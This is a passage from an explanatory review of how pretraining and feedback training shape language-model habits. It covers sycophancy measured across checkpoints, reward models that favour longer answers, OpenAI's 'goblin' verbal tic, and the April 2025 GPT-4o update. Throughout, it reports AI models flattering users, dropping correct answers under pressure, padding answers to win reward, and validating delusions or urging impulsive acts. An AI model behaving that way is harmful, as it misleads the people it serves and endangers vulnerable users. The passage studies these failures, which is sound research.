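Gupta and colleagues then tested whether a base model's internal activity could predict which questions the assistant would later give in on, beyond what question difficulty explained. It could, weakly, in three of the four families where base models rarely gave in. The corresponding signal in the assistants was three to five times as strong, which they describe as amplification. But the two signals pointed in almost unrelated directions (an average cosine of 0.04 to 0.10, where 1 would mean the same direction), so training may have created most of the later signal rather than strengthened the earlier one.

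### How much a model yields, and on which questions

The largest of these studies, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 lineages. Each trial begins with a short account that raises a moral question, such as one in which the narrator put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint starts from the same position. The user then states an opinion, questions the verdict or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

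At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark, which put no pressure on it. Huang and Cai therefore need the neutral remark as a baseline, and they count only the extra changes that pressure produces.

By this measure, yielding was usually present before post-training, but it began at different points in different models. In OLMo 3, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. Two thousand steps into mid-training, by which point the developers had added instruction-style text, the increase was 59 points. K2-Horizon already yielded at its earliest published checkpoint. In Apertus, the effect was only 10 points in the base model and grew to 27 with supervised fine-tuning. The effect typically changed by 11 points between the base and finished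 models, rising in some and falling in others.

The base model, however, typically gave little indication of which questions the finished model would yield on. For each checkpoint, Huang and Cai recorded how strongly pressure moved the model on each of 240 accounts. They then used an earlier checkpoint's record to predict the finished model's, after allowing for how each checkpoint answered without pressure. Across 29 lineages, the base model's record typically reduced the remaining error by just 3%. The reduction was 39% to 89% for SFT checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and mostly 78% to 97% for DPO checkpoints in the pipelines that published them.

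The pattern of how much pressure affected each question depended heavily on the training that came after the base model. The base model's pattern would have survived if that training had added the same amount to the effect on every question. Hermes 3 and Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant come from the same base model, but on the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% for Meta's assistant. The main exception was five OLMo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning from the base model, without SFT. For these, the base model removed between 33% and 94% of the error.

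Preference training can therefore greatly change which conversations contain flattery without changing the overall rate. A company that compared only the overall rates before and after training might conclude that nothing had happened.

### Why the studies disagree about base models

In conversation, Yang and colleagues found that base models gave up right answers 59% to 78% of the time. Huang and Cai also found that base models often yielded, but Yao and colleagues found that they rarely did. Part of the conflict seems to come from what the user says. Yao and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3. It gave up no more than a fifth of its answers after a bare objection, however firm, but switched about half the time when the user named another answer. Yang and colleagues' simulated users also argued for other answers, and their figure for the same model was 59%. Much of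 the gap therefore closes when the user names another answer, though the studies also used different questions.

The number of options probably matters for the same reason. Huang and Cai's model could answer only "wrong" or "acceptable", so an objection to one answer implied the other, even if it gave no alternative. The main exception to Yao and colleagues' finding was a data set with two options per question.

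It also matters whether the user challenges the model's own answer or one planted in the conversation. The model might never have given the planted verdict itself, so dropping it can mean returning to its own view. Huang and Cai accept this, since they measure yielding whether or not it corrects a mistake. Yang and colleagues used the model's own answers, but their score includes changes that any second message would have caused. OLMo 3 often abandoned a verdict after a neutral remark, so some of Yang and colleagues' high figures for base models may reflect instability more than deference.

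Base models are also hard to question in a conversation because they haven't yet learned to hold one. Yang and colleagues had to discard replies in which a base model invented new questions for itself. Yao and colleagues had to leave out the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter after the user's second message. Huang and Cai used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, and when they switched to the finished model's chat format, early OLMo 3 checkpoints failed their comprehension check. The studies therefore kept the base models, or the replies, that already looked most like an assistant's.

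Two studies still disagree about how readily base models change their answers. Yao and colleagues found that, when given a single message and no earlier answer to defend, base models often changed their answers more readily than assistants did. Gupta and colleagues found that three of the same base models almost never changed theirs. Yao and colleagues say that their measure of influence reconciles the two studies, but the raw rates conflict. Differences in prompt wording could explain this, although Yao and colleagues tested base models in both plain and chat formats and found that the format neither created nor removed the behaviour.

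Whether flattery came before preference training depends on the kind of flattery, and a single sycophancy score would average over the differences. Many base models already agreed with stated opinions. Comforting people who were in the wrong mostly began with SFT. Giving in to an objection that gave no reasons became more common during SFT in some models and during DPO in others, and the particular questions on which a model gives in became stable only in the last stages of training.

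### Text from models that had already had preference training

A habit that seems to enter a model through SFT may have begun in another company's preference training, because much of the SFT data that Yang and colleagues examined came from more advanced models that had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. As a first check, they scored a collection of human preferences from Stanford and found it less sycophantic than either the SFT or the preference data, but this isn't direct evidence about the data used to train the advanced models.

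Blank and colleagues' experiment shows that such a transfer can happen. They dropped the rejected answers and used only the chosen ones, which various other models had written, for SFT. These answers contained no backing down, but training on them still made OLMo 3 more likely to back down, by less than half as much as DPO did. A developer could therefore remove every visibly flattering reply from its SFT data and still pass on some of the habit.

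Even a base model may be influenced by preference training. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. They suggest that this may help explain why its base model gave in so readily, though they couldn't test the idea.

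## How do long answers and verbal habits grow under feedback?

Flattery is hard to track through training, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. Answer length and pet words are easier because a program can count them. OpenAI has published an account of one such word, "goblin", that covers several generations of ChatGPT.

### From fuller answers to longer ones

People often have good reason to prefer the fuller of two answers. Someone who asks how to prune a rose is better served by an answer that spends an extra sentence on the right month to do it. But the data used to train a reward model records only which answer the rater preferred, not why. Recognizing useful information takes some knowledge of roses, but almost every pair of answers also differs in length, which is easy to detect. If the reward model learns to score length, the chatbot can earn a higher score by padding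 its answers with material that no rater wanted.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the extent of this in early RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, and Stack contains upvotes on technical answers. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, and for one of them it was told, for example, to be unhelpful.

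| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

A token is a word or a piece of one. For the last row, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all the gain came from writing more. Stack's answers had less room to grow because they were already close to the length limit.

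The WebGPT raters chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet length largely determined the scores of the reward model trained on their choices. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models gave the two answers in most pairs similar scores. Where the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, even in pairs where the raters had preferred the shorter one.

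The researchers then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. AI judges, standing in for human raters, preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two data sets, the length rule did slightly better than the reward model. Any preference the judges had for length can't fully explain these results. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, the WebGPT answers were even longer but won only 48% of the time. Training for length had evidently changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged empty repetition, so the model had to add description to reach the target length.

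Those experiments are three years old, and developers have since tried to remove the preference for length. *One Bias After Another* shows that some of them overcorrected. The paper pairs wrong answers to school mathematics problems with right answers that are either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480 words). An older reward model picked the right answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. Yet across a broader range of answers, one of these newer models still tended to score longer answers higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model. Some of that correlation may be justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

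AI judges, which now supply many of the comparisons used in training, also differ. Of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026), most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When one answer had been cut short, all five chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases. Whether feedback lengthens or shortens a chatbot's answers therefore depends a good deal on which judge or reward model its developer uses.

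### When an answer becomes too long

Every answer has some length, whereas an assistant can go a whole day without flattering anyone. Feedback can therefore only move a model's usual length up or down, and the failure begins when an answer is longer than the reader needs. With other habits, feedback might add something the model didn't do before, such as a recipe assistant mentioning children it made up.

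In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) set that limit separately for each of 304 prompts. They chose prompts that need only a brief answer, such as a request for the name of the largest planet, and for each wrote the shortest answer that would still be correct, clear and sufficient (here, "Jupiter"). A model's score is the number of characters it writes beyond the length of that answer.

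GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy of 76 assistants, with about 23 extra characters on the researchers' combined index. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could be chance. Wordiness also varied by task within the same model. Grok-4-fast typically added 1.5 characters to a one-line coding answer and 153.5 to a simple fact. Borisov and colleagues think post-training is largely responsible, which is plausible, but they compared finished products rather than stages of training. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

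A modest increase in average length can greatly increase the number of answers that are too long. Suppose the lengths of an assistant's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 100 words and a standard deviation of 20, and readers lose patience at 150 words. About 0.6% of answers are too long. If feedback raises the average to 130 without changing the spread, about 16% are too long, roughly 26 times as many. Users would reasonably say the assistant had become long-winded, although its average answer grew by 30%.

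For less patient readers, whose limit is 110 words, 31% of the answers were already too long at release, and 84% are too long after the feedback. With this limit, the fault looks like an old one that got worse, while with a limit of 150 words it looks almost entirely like a product of feedback, even though the model and its training are the same in both cases. People may also disagree about which answers count as flattery, but they agree that ideally there would be none. The ideal length of an answer depends on the question and the reader, and an answer can also be too short.

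### OpenAI's goblins

A favourite word is closer to flattery, because a model can answer without using it. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". By this definition, the word "goblin" may be a tic in an explanation of insurance exclusions, though not in a fairy tale about goblins.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how such a tic grew. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming.

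GPT-5.4 came out a few months later, with more mentions of goblins. In a post on the forum Hacker News, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 counted three mentions in the space of four messages, including the warning "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". OpenAI investigated again and found that the word was concentrated among people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt (standing instructions) that told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as other answers.

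The instructions called for whimsy, which explains some of this, but they don't mention goblins. OpenAI therefore looked at the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked. The reweighting formula predicts growth under this condition, but OpenAI did not publish the size of the score advantage, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much growth to expect.

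OpenAI had built this reward itself to teach a style, so users' votes may have played no part. The pattern still matches what Singhal and colleagues found with length. The developers wanted playfulness, mentioning a goblin is an easy way to seem playful, and the reward favored such mentions. OpenAI does not explain why the reward favored goblins and gremlins rather than other whimsical images.

### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

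A third of the mentions of goblins appeared in answers where the Nerdy personality was switched off. OpenAI had applied the reward only to training examples with the Nerdy instructions, but the same network produces all the answers. The company tracked the two words during training and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy answers to the others.

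Figures from ChatGPT's live traffic show a less even spread. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports how use of "goblin" changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality. It rose by 3,881% in Nerdy answers, 737% in Quirky ones, 265% in Friendly ones and 64% under the default personality, which most resembles an ordinary chat. It fell in Efficient and Professional answers. Live answers come from a fully trained model, and later stages of training may have weakened the habit everywhere except where the instructions still encouraged it. Transfer in equal proportion can't by itself explain why goblins were so concentrated in Nerdy answers, because multiplying the rates in Nerdy and other answers by the same number leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

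Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned copies of two small models on answers that always included the word "goblin", training each copy under a single system prompt, then tested it under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. With some more distinctive training prompts, the habit appeared mostly under the prompt used in training.

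Zhao and colleagues repeated this with three other habits, including sycophancy, for 120 trained copies in all. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. No one has published this measurement for the Nerdy prompt in OpenAI's models. Those models also learned the word from a reward, whereas Zhao and colleagues taught it by imitation. Still, the result makes it less surprising that training under one set of instructions can change the answers people get without those instructions.

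Earlier training also affected how widely a habit spread. Zhao and colleagues measured confinement as the rate of a habit under its training prompt minus its average rate under the others. When they trained a model to mention goblins under a distinctive prompt, the difference was 63.5 percentage points. When they had first trained the same habit with no system prompt, the difference after the second round was only 4.8 points. Part of this wider spread must be left over from the first round, which had already taught the model to mention goblins in ordinary use. But first-round training on one habit also made different habits spread more widely in the second round, which leftovers can't explain. A company that teaches a new model a playful personality may therefore see it spread more widely than it did the first time.

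### How common were goblins before the reward?

OpenAI reported that use of the word rose by 175% but did not give the starting rate. A rise of that size could take a word from four in a million answers to eleven in a million, or from four in a hundred to eleven in a hundred. OpenAI also did not say how often the models used the word before any training with the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell from its account how weak the original tendency was.

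The tendency seems to be older than GPT-5.1. OpenAI says that the pattern "may have started earlier". Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a blog post based on its author's chat history, dates the first "gremlin" to November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" to March 2025. The words seemed to come up when the author wrote casually. The post suggests that the model picked them up from social media, where Tumblr users have long called themselves goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI reportedly arranged in 2024 to train on Tumblr's data. The author admits that this is a guess, and one person's chats can't show how common the words were across users. Engineers were also blaming faults on gremlins long before chatbots existed, so a model could have learned the metaphor from many kinds of text.

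Asking an old model about goblins would not recover the missing rate. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested several models by asking each one ten times for its favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n". GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never, which is almost the reverse of their ranking for goblin use in live traffic. *Goblin Mode* treated the scarcity of goblins in this and similar tests as evidence against preference training as the cause. But the habit was to mention creatures in the middle of playful explanations, so a one-word answer could not show it.

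The audit also leaves some doubt about how much of the growth the reward caused. The comparison of scores shows that the reward favoured goblins, and the growth during training fits that. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and count the mentions of goblins in each version's answers, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers fell sharply when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but that is weak evidence about training, because removing the personality's instructions would have reduced the mentions even if the model had not changed.

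### One model's habit becomes the next model's starting point

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy answers out of the comparison. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

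OpenAI describes this as a loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model produces more answers like these. The company then uses some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to use the word "goblin". Text can pass on a habit even if the new model shares none of the old one's weights. OLMo 3 similarly learned to back down by training on answers that other models had written.

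Copying alone would pass the habit on at about its existing rate, but selecting which answers to copy can increase it. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention goblins, and its developers keep only high-scoring answers for training the next model. If half of the goblin answers pass and a quarter of the others do, about 2% of the training examples contain goblins. The next model then starts at about twice the old rate before any reward has acted on it directly. OpenAI has not said what share of GPT-5.5's examples contained the words, or whether the old reward also acted on GPT-5.5 during training, so the contribution of the reused text is unknown.

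Small increases multiply over several generations of models. If a word appeared in one of every 10,000 answers, and reward and reused data together tripled its frequency in each new model, it would appear in 81 of every 10,000 after four generations. Developers comparing the fourth model with the third would find that an existing habit had tripled, while someone comparing it with the original would find that training had produced 80 of every 81 occurrences.

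The same choice of baseline changes how we describe GPT-5.5. If the baseline is GPT-5.5 at release, the model already has the habit of mentioning goblins, and wider use could only reveal it. If the baseline is the model before GPT-5.1, most of the goblin mentions in later models are additions, and at least some of them probably came from OpenAI's own reward. If we go back to GPT-4o, the transcripts already contain a few mentions of gremlins, and there is no published record of how that habit arose.

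## Can a test tell a strengthened tendency from a new one?

If OpenAI kept checkpoints from before the Nerdy reward, it could give them ordinary prompts and count how often their answers mention goblins. Researchers have mostly developed such tests to settle whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. The tests can also be tried on habits such as flattery, with some changes.

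### Sampling the earlier model

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce in practice within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. Post-training counts as elicitation when it makes behaviours in that support more frequent, and as creation when it adds new behaviours to the support. They describe four situations, or regimes.

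| Regime | The behaviour in the earlier model | What makes it common |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Appears regularly in ordinary use | Examples or preferences make it steadier |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but turns up in a large enough sample | A reward picks out the rare cases |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Needs several unlikely steps in a row, so sampling rarely completes it | Search, tools or rewards for partial progress |
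| Unsupported | Has zero probability | New information, or a different model or way of learning |

The hypothetical assistant whose flattering answers rose from 2% to 29% is a case of tail reweighting, because a few hundred samples taken before any feedback would have shown the habit. The same would be true if flattery rose to 89%.

Li and Liu use a sampling budget because almost no text has zero probability, but the result depends on the size of that budget. If a model does something once in 10,000 answers, 64 samples have a 0.6% chance of catching it, 1,024 samples have about a 10% chance, and 100,000 samples almost certainly will. Li and Liu accept this and offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single correct way to measure it.

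For a released product, the budget could be the number of answers that users receive or the number that the model writes during training.

A test can include too few attempts to detect an ability that training later strengthens. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings without showing them any problems that combined the two. Before reinforcement learning, Google's Gemma 3 1B solved none of 150 combined problems in 64 tries each. Afterwards, it solved 48% of them on the first try. Qu then checked the records of the starting model's 128,000 attempts at the 2,000 training problems, compared with 9,600 attempts in the test, and found that the model had solved six of the training problems at least once.

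In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by studying chess, where a position has few enough legal moves to estimate the probability of each one. They trained models on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding only fully correct solutions. On easy puzzles, this mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, which they call tail discovery. By that threshold, flattery with a 2% probability would count as nearly absent, although Li and Liu would call it accessible.

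On the harder puzzles, training also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred, even though wrong moves never earned a reward. A tendency can therefore grow during training without the reward favouring it, so comparing the model before and after feedback can't by itself show that feedback caused the change.

### Measuring how much the model had to learn

Another kind of test measures the information that training writes into a model, on the theory that bringing out an existing ability takes little and teaching a new one takes a lot. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start by recording how badly the model predicts the right answer to each training example just before it trains on that example. They express this as a cost in bits. The cost is 1 bit if the model gives the right answer a probability of one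 half, 2 bits for a quarter, and so on. The total over the first pass through all n examples is the description length, or MDL. They then subtract what n new examples would cost the finished model:

excess description length = MDL − n × (finished model's average cost per new example)

Suppose two models each train on ten examples. Both start out giving the right answer a 50% chance, a loss of 1 bit, and finish at 93%, a loss of 0.1 bits. Model A improves after a single example, so its losses are 1, 0.2 and then 0.1 eight times, a total of 2 bits. Model B's losses are 1 bit for each of the first five examples, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 7.1. Ten examples at the final loss would total 1 bit, and subtracting that leaves 1 bit for model A and 6.1 for model B. Both improved by the same amount, but model B took in about six times as much information, which suggests that model A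 already had most of the information required.

The experiments that accompany this theory support it for abilities. *Bits That Count* found that, when training elicits an ability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance. In a more direct check, Donoway and colleagues taught a model a skill such as multiplication in advance, and the later task then needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is good evidence because they knew what the model had already learned. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of adjustable parameters instead, and finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen ones can recover up to half of the performance gap.

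The measure has limits even for ability. It depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues developed it for supervised fine-tuning, so it would need extending to cover preference training or reinforcement learning. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a related measure, based on compression, on made-up labels carrying between 4 and 512 bits of information. This second measure did not simply rise with the number of bits.

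Flattery poses a deeper difficulty because a base model can imitate a blunt critic as well as a flatterer, and a handful of examples might turn it into either one. Similarly, Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and that one example may be enough to show a model which kind of answer is wanted. If a model needs little training to become either a critic or a flatterer, this shows that it could already play both parts, but not which one it tended to play.

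### Models with a known past

Developers rarely publish all of their pretraining text, so outsiders usually can't check whether a behaviour was in it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on mixtures of text they had chosen. The mixtures included up to three collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognizable format, two in different styles of code and one in prose. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. The models soon converged on a single format and largely dropped the others.

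Every format came from the pretraining data, so reinforcement learning created none of them. But the starting model gave little indication of which would win. One model began with 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in the other, and the rarer format took over. When the researchers doubled the amount of the more common format in pretraining, the starting shares were about the same, but the more common format won, even though its answers were less accurate. A larger model, trained on all three collections, settled on prose, which had been its rarest format. The most accurate format won in most runs, but counting formats beforehand would barely have distinguished the two models that ended up with different code formats.

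In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found that a model can also learn to use different methods for different problems. They taught a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working either forwards from the first number or backwards from the result. At first, the model picked a method at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy on long problems rose from 47% to 96%. When 90% of the training problems suited the forward method, the model used that method in about 90% of its answers.

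The forward method had become much more common because the mix of problems had changed. A similar change could mislead a company that counts flattery in its users' conversations. If more people start sharing poems, the count may rise even though the model treats each poem as it did before.

### New behaviour from old parts

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw reinforcement learning select and improve methods, but never produce a new one. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did see new methods. They pretrained a small model on made-up rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a particular letter. Many of the strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time in the space allowed.

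With 1,024 tries per problem, the starting model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve even the hardest kinds of problems within 16 tries. It had learned shortcuts, such as combining the two rules above to replace "bae" with "a" in one step. The pretraining data contained only single steps.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which they first fine-tuned to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. The fine-tuned model rarely solved the longer problems in 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of the 160 in 16 tries, using a valid shortcut every time.

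It is hard to say that training revealed these shortcuts, because a frozen copy would almost never have produced a complete solution that needed them. But "created" leaves out the role of pretraining, since training built the new shortcuts only from parts that were already there and partly organized. The letter-replacing model developed shortcuts reliably only if its pretraining data had often contained several reductions in a row. When the data contained about as many reductions but they were more scattered, the shortcuts largely failed to appear.

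A model's behavior could develop in the same way. Suppose a travel assistant remembers where its users have been and, in unrelated conversations, occasionally compliments them. After the company trains it on thumbs-up votes, it starts praising users' past trips just before suggesting an expensive hotel. Before this training, testers could have found the memory and the compliments, but not the sales technique that combines them.

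Training doesn't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. Two of Qu's three models could do both operations almost perfectly but solved no combined problems after reinforcement learning, apparently because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five problems only if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. The letter-replacing model may have done better because 60% of its training problems needed no shortcut, so it could earn rewards while still using single steps.

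Testing for the parts can also mislead. Some of Qu's models almost always failed at one operation when asked to do it alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. A tester who saw only the isolated failures would have wrongly concluded that these models lacked the operation.

### From ability to habit

Many of these tests count a success if any one of 16, 64 or 1,024 attempts works. For a mathematics problem this makes sense, because someone can keep the correct solution and throw the others away. But a person who shares a poem gets one answer, so the relevant measure for flattery is how often a single answer flatters.

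One gushing reply in 1,024 samples therefore shows only that a base model can flatter, which we could also learn by asking it for praise. Flattery is also harder to score than mathematics, because someone has to judge whether a poem deserved the praise it got.

A better test for flattery would compare three versions of a model: the checkpoint from just before training on user feedback, the checkpoint from just after, and a control trained from the earlier checkpoint in the same way but without the feedback signal. All three would get the same prompts, instructions and memory settings, and no prompt would ask for praise. Some prompts would contain good work and others mediocre work, so that judges could tell deserved praise from flattery. The judges would not know which version wrote each answer.

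Suppose the earlier checkpoint flatters in 2% of its answers, the control in 5% and the model trained on feedback in 29%. The rest of the training accounts for 3 points of the increase and the feedback signal for 24. Without the control, the company might have attributed all 27 points to feedback. Meta's chatbot trial had such a control, the version that gave no weight to users' heart reactions.

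The company would need many answers to each prompt, and it should report the rate for each kind of prompt as well as the average. If the earlier checkpoint never flatters in 10,000 independent answers, its true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, but it may not be zero. A product that gives a billion answers a day could still give nearly 300,000 flattering ones.

The control has a weakness too, because removing the feedback signal gives the other rewards more influence, and those might reduce flattery. A second control could keep the signal but shuffle the votes among the answers, much as Donoway and colleagues shuffled labels to check that their measure fell to nearly zero. Each control requires repeating part of the training, preferably several times because runs differ. This is expensive for a large model, and outsiders usually have neither the earlier checkpoint nor the votes.

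Even with perfect controls, the 24 points would not be due to feedback alone. By the reweighting formula, an advantage that raises flattery from 2% to 29% would raise it from 0.1% to only about 2%. To test this, the company could train most of the flattery out of the earlier checkpoint and then apply the same feedback. If flattery stayed rare, the original tendency mattered a great deal. If it climbed back to 29%, feedback may be able to produce the failure from almost nothing, or the training meant to remove the tendency may have only hidden it.

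## Is a strengthened tendency revealed, created or neither?

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT overly flattering. OpenAI had the earlier model and its users' votes, so it could have run an experiment like the one just described, but it published only an account of what went wrong, without such a comparison. People can therefore still describe the update in at least four ways: use revealed the flattery, feedback created it, feedback strengthened it, or it grew because something stopped holding it back.

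### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An early sign of trouble came in March, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by The Star. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week that spring.

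OpenAI was preparing an update that combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of a user's earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. These votes are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Engineers made many versions of the model and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, according to the same investigation as reprinted in Khaleej Times. They then ran A/B tests, in which small groups of users tried different versions. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before users see a model, also "generally looked good", but none of the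 offline tests used to decide releases tracked sycophancy.

According to OpenAI, some of the people who test a model by talking to it thought this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the *Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The two accounts conflict on whether anyone had identified the fault before release. In both, OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts.

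The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

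OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that users' votes can favour agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift we saw".

### Four descriptions of one update

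There is some evidence that deployment revealed a fault GPT-4o already had. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the puzzling emails arrived a month before the update. The Decoder's summary suggests that the March version, which OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. But hundreds of millions of people were already using that version, so wider use can't explain why the flattery became so much more obvious within a few days. OpenAI could show how much of the flattery predated the update by giving both versions the same ordinary prompts and publishing how often each one flattered users.

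The main reason to say that feedback created the failure is that the update introduced a new reward signal that can favour agreement, and complaints followed at once. Some of the behaviours OpenAI listed, such as urging people to act on impulse, may also have been new, even if plain flattery was not.

It is unclear how new the votes were. In its first statement, OpenAI described teaching its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as if this were normal practice. Three days later, it called the votes an additional signal that the update had introduced. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's longer account, was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the company had used the votes this way, because it had been collecting them for a couple of years. If earlier versions had also learned from votes, a comparison of March with April would miss part of their effect. To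 isolate the effect of the new reward, OpenAI would need to train a control model without it and measure the rate of each behaviour on its list separately.

OpenAI's description of the new model as "noticeably more sycophantic" suggests amplification, since it implies that the old one was already somewhat sycophantic. But OpenAI used the word "amplifying" about the shift, and seems to have meant that the votes added to a change that other parts of the update had started. The tendency itself was amplified if the old model flattered users at all, which the events of March make likely. We don't know how often it did, so we can't tell whether flattery doubled or became fifty times as common.

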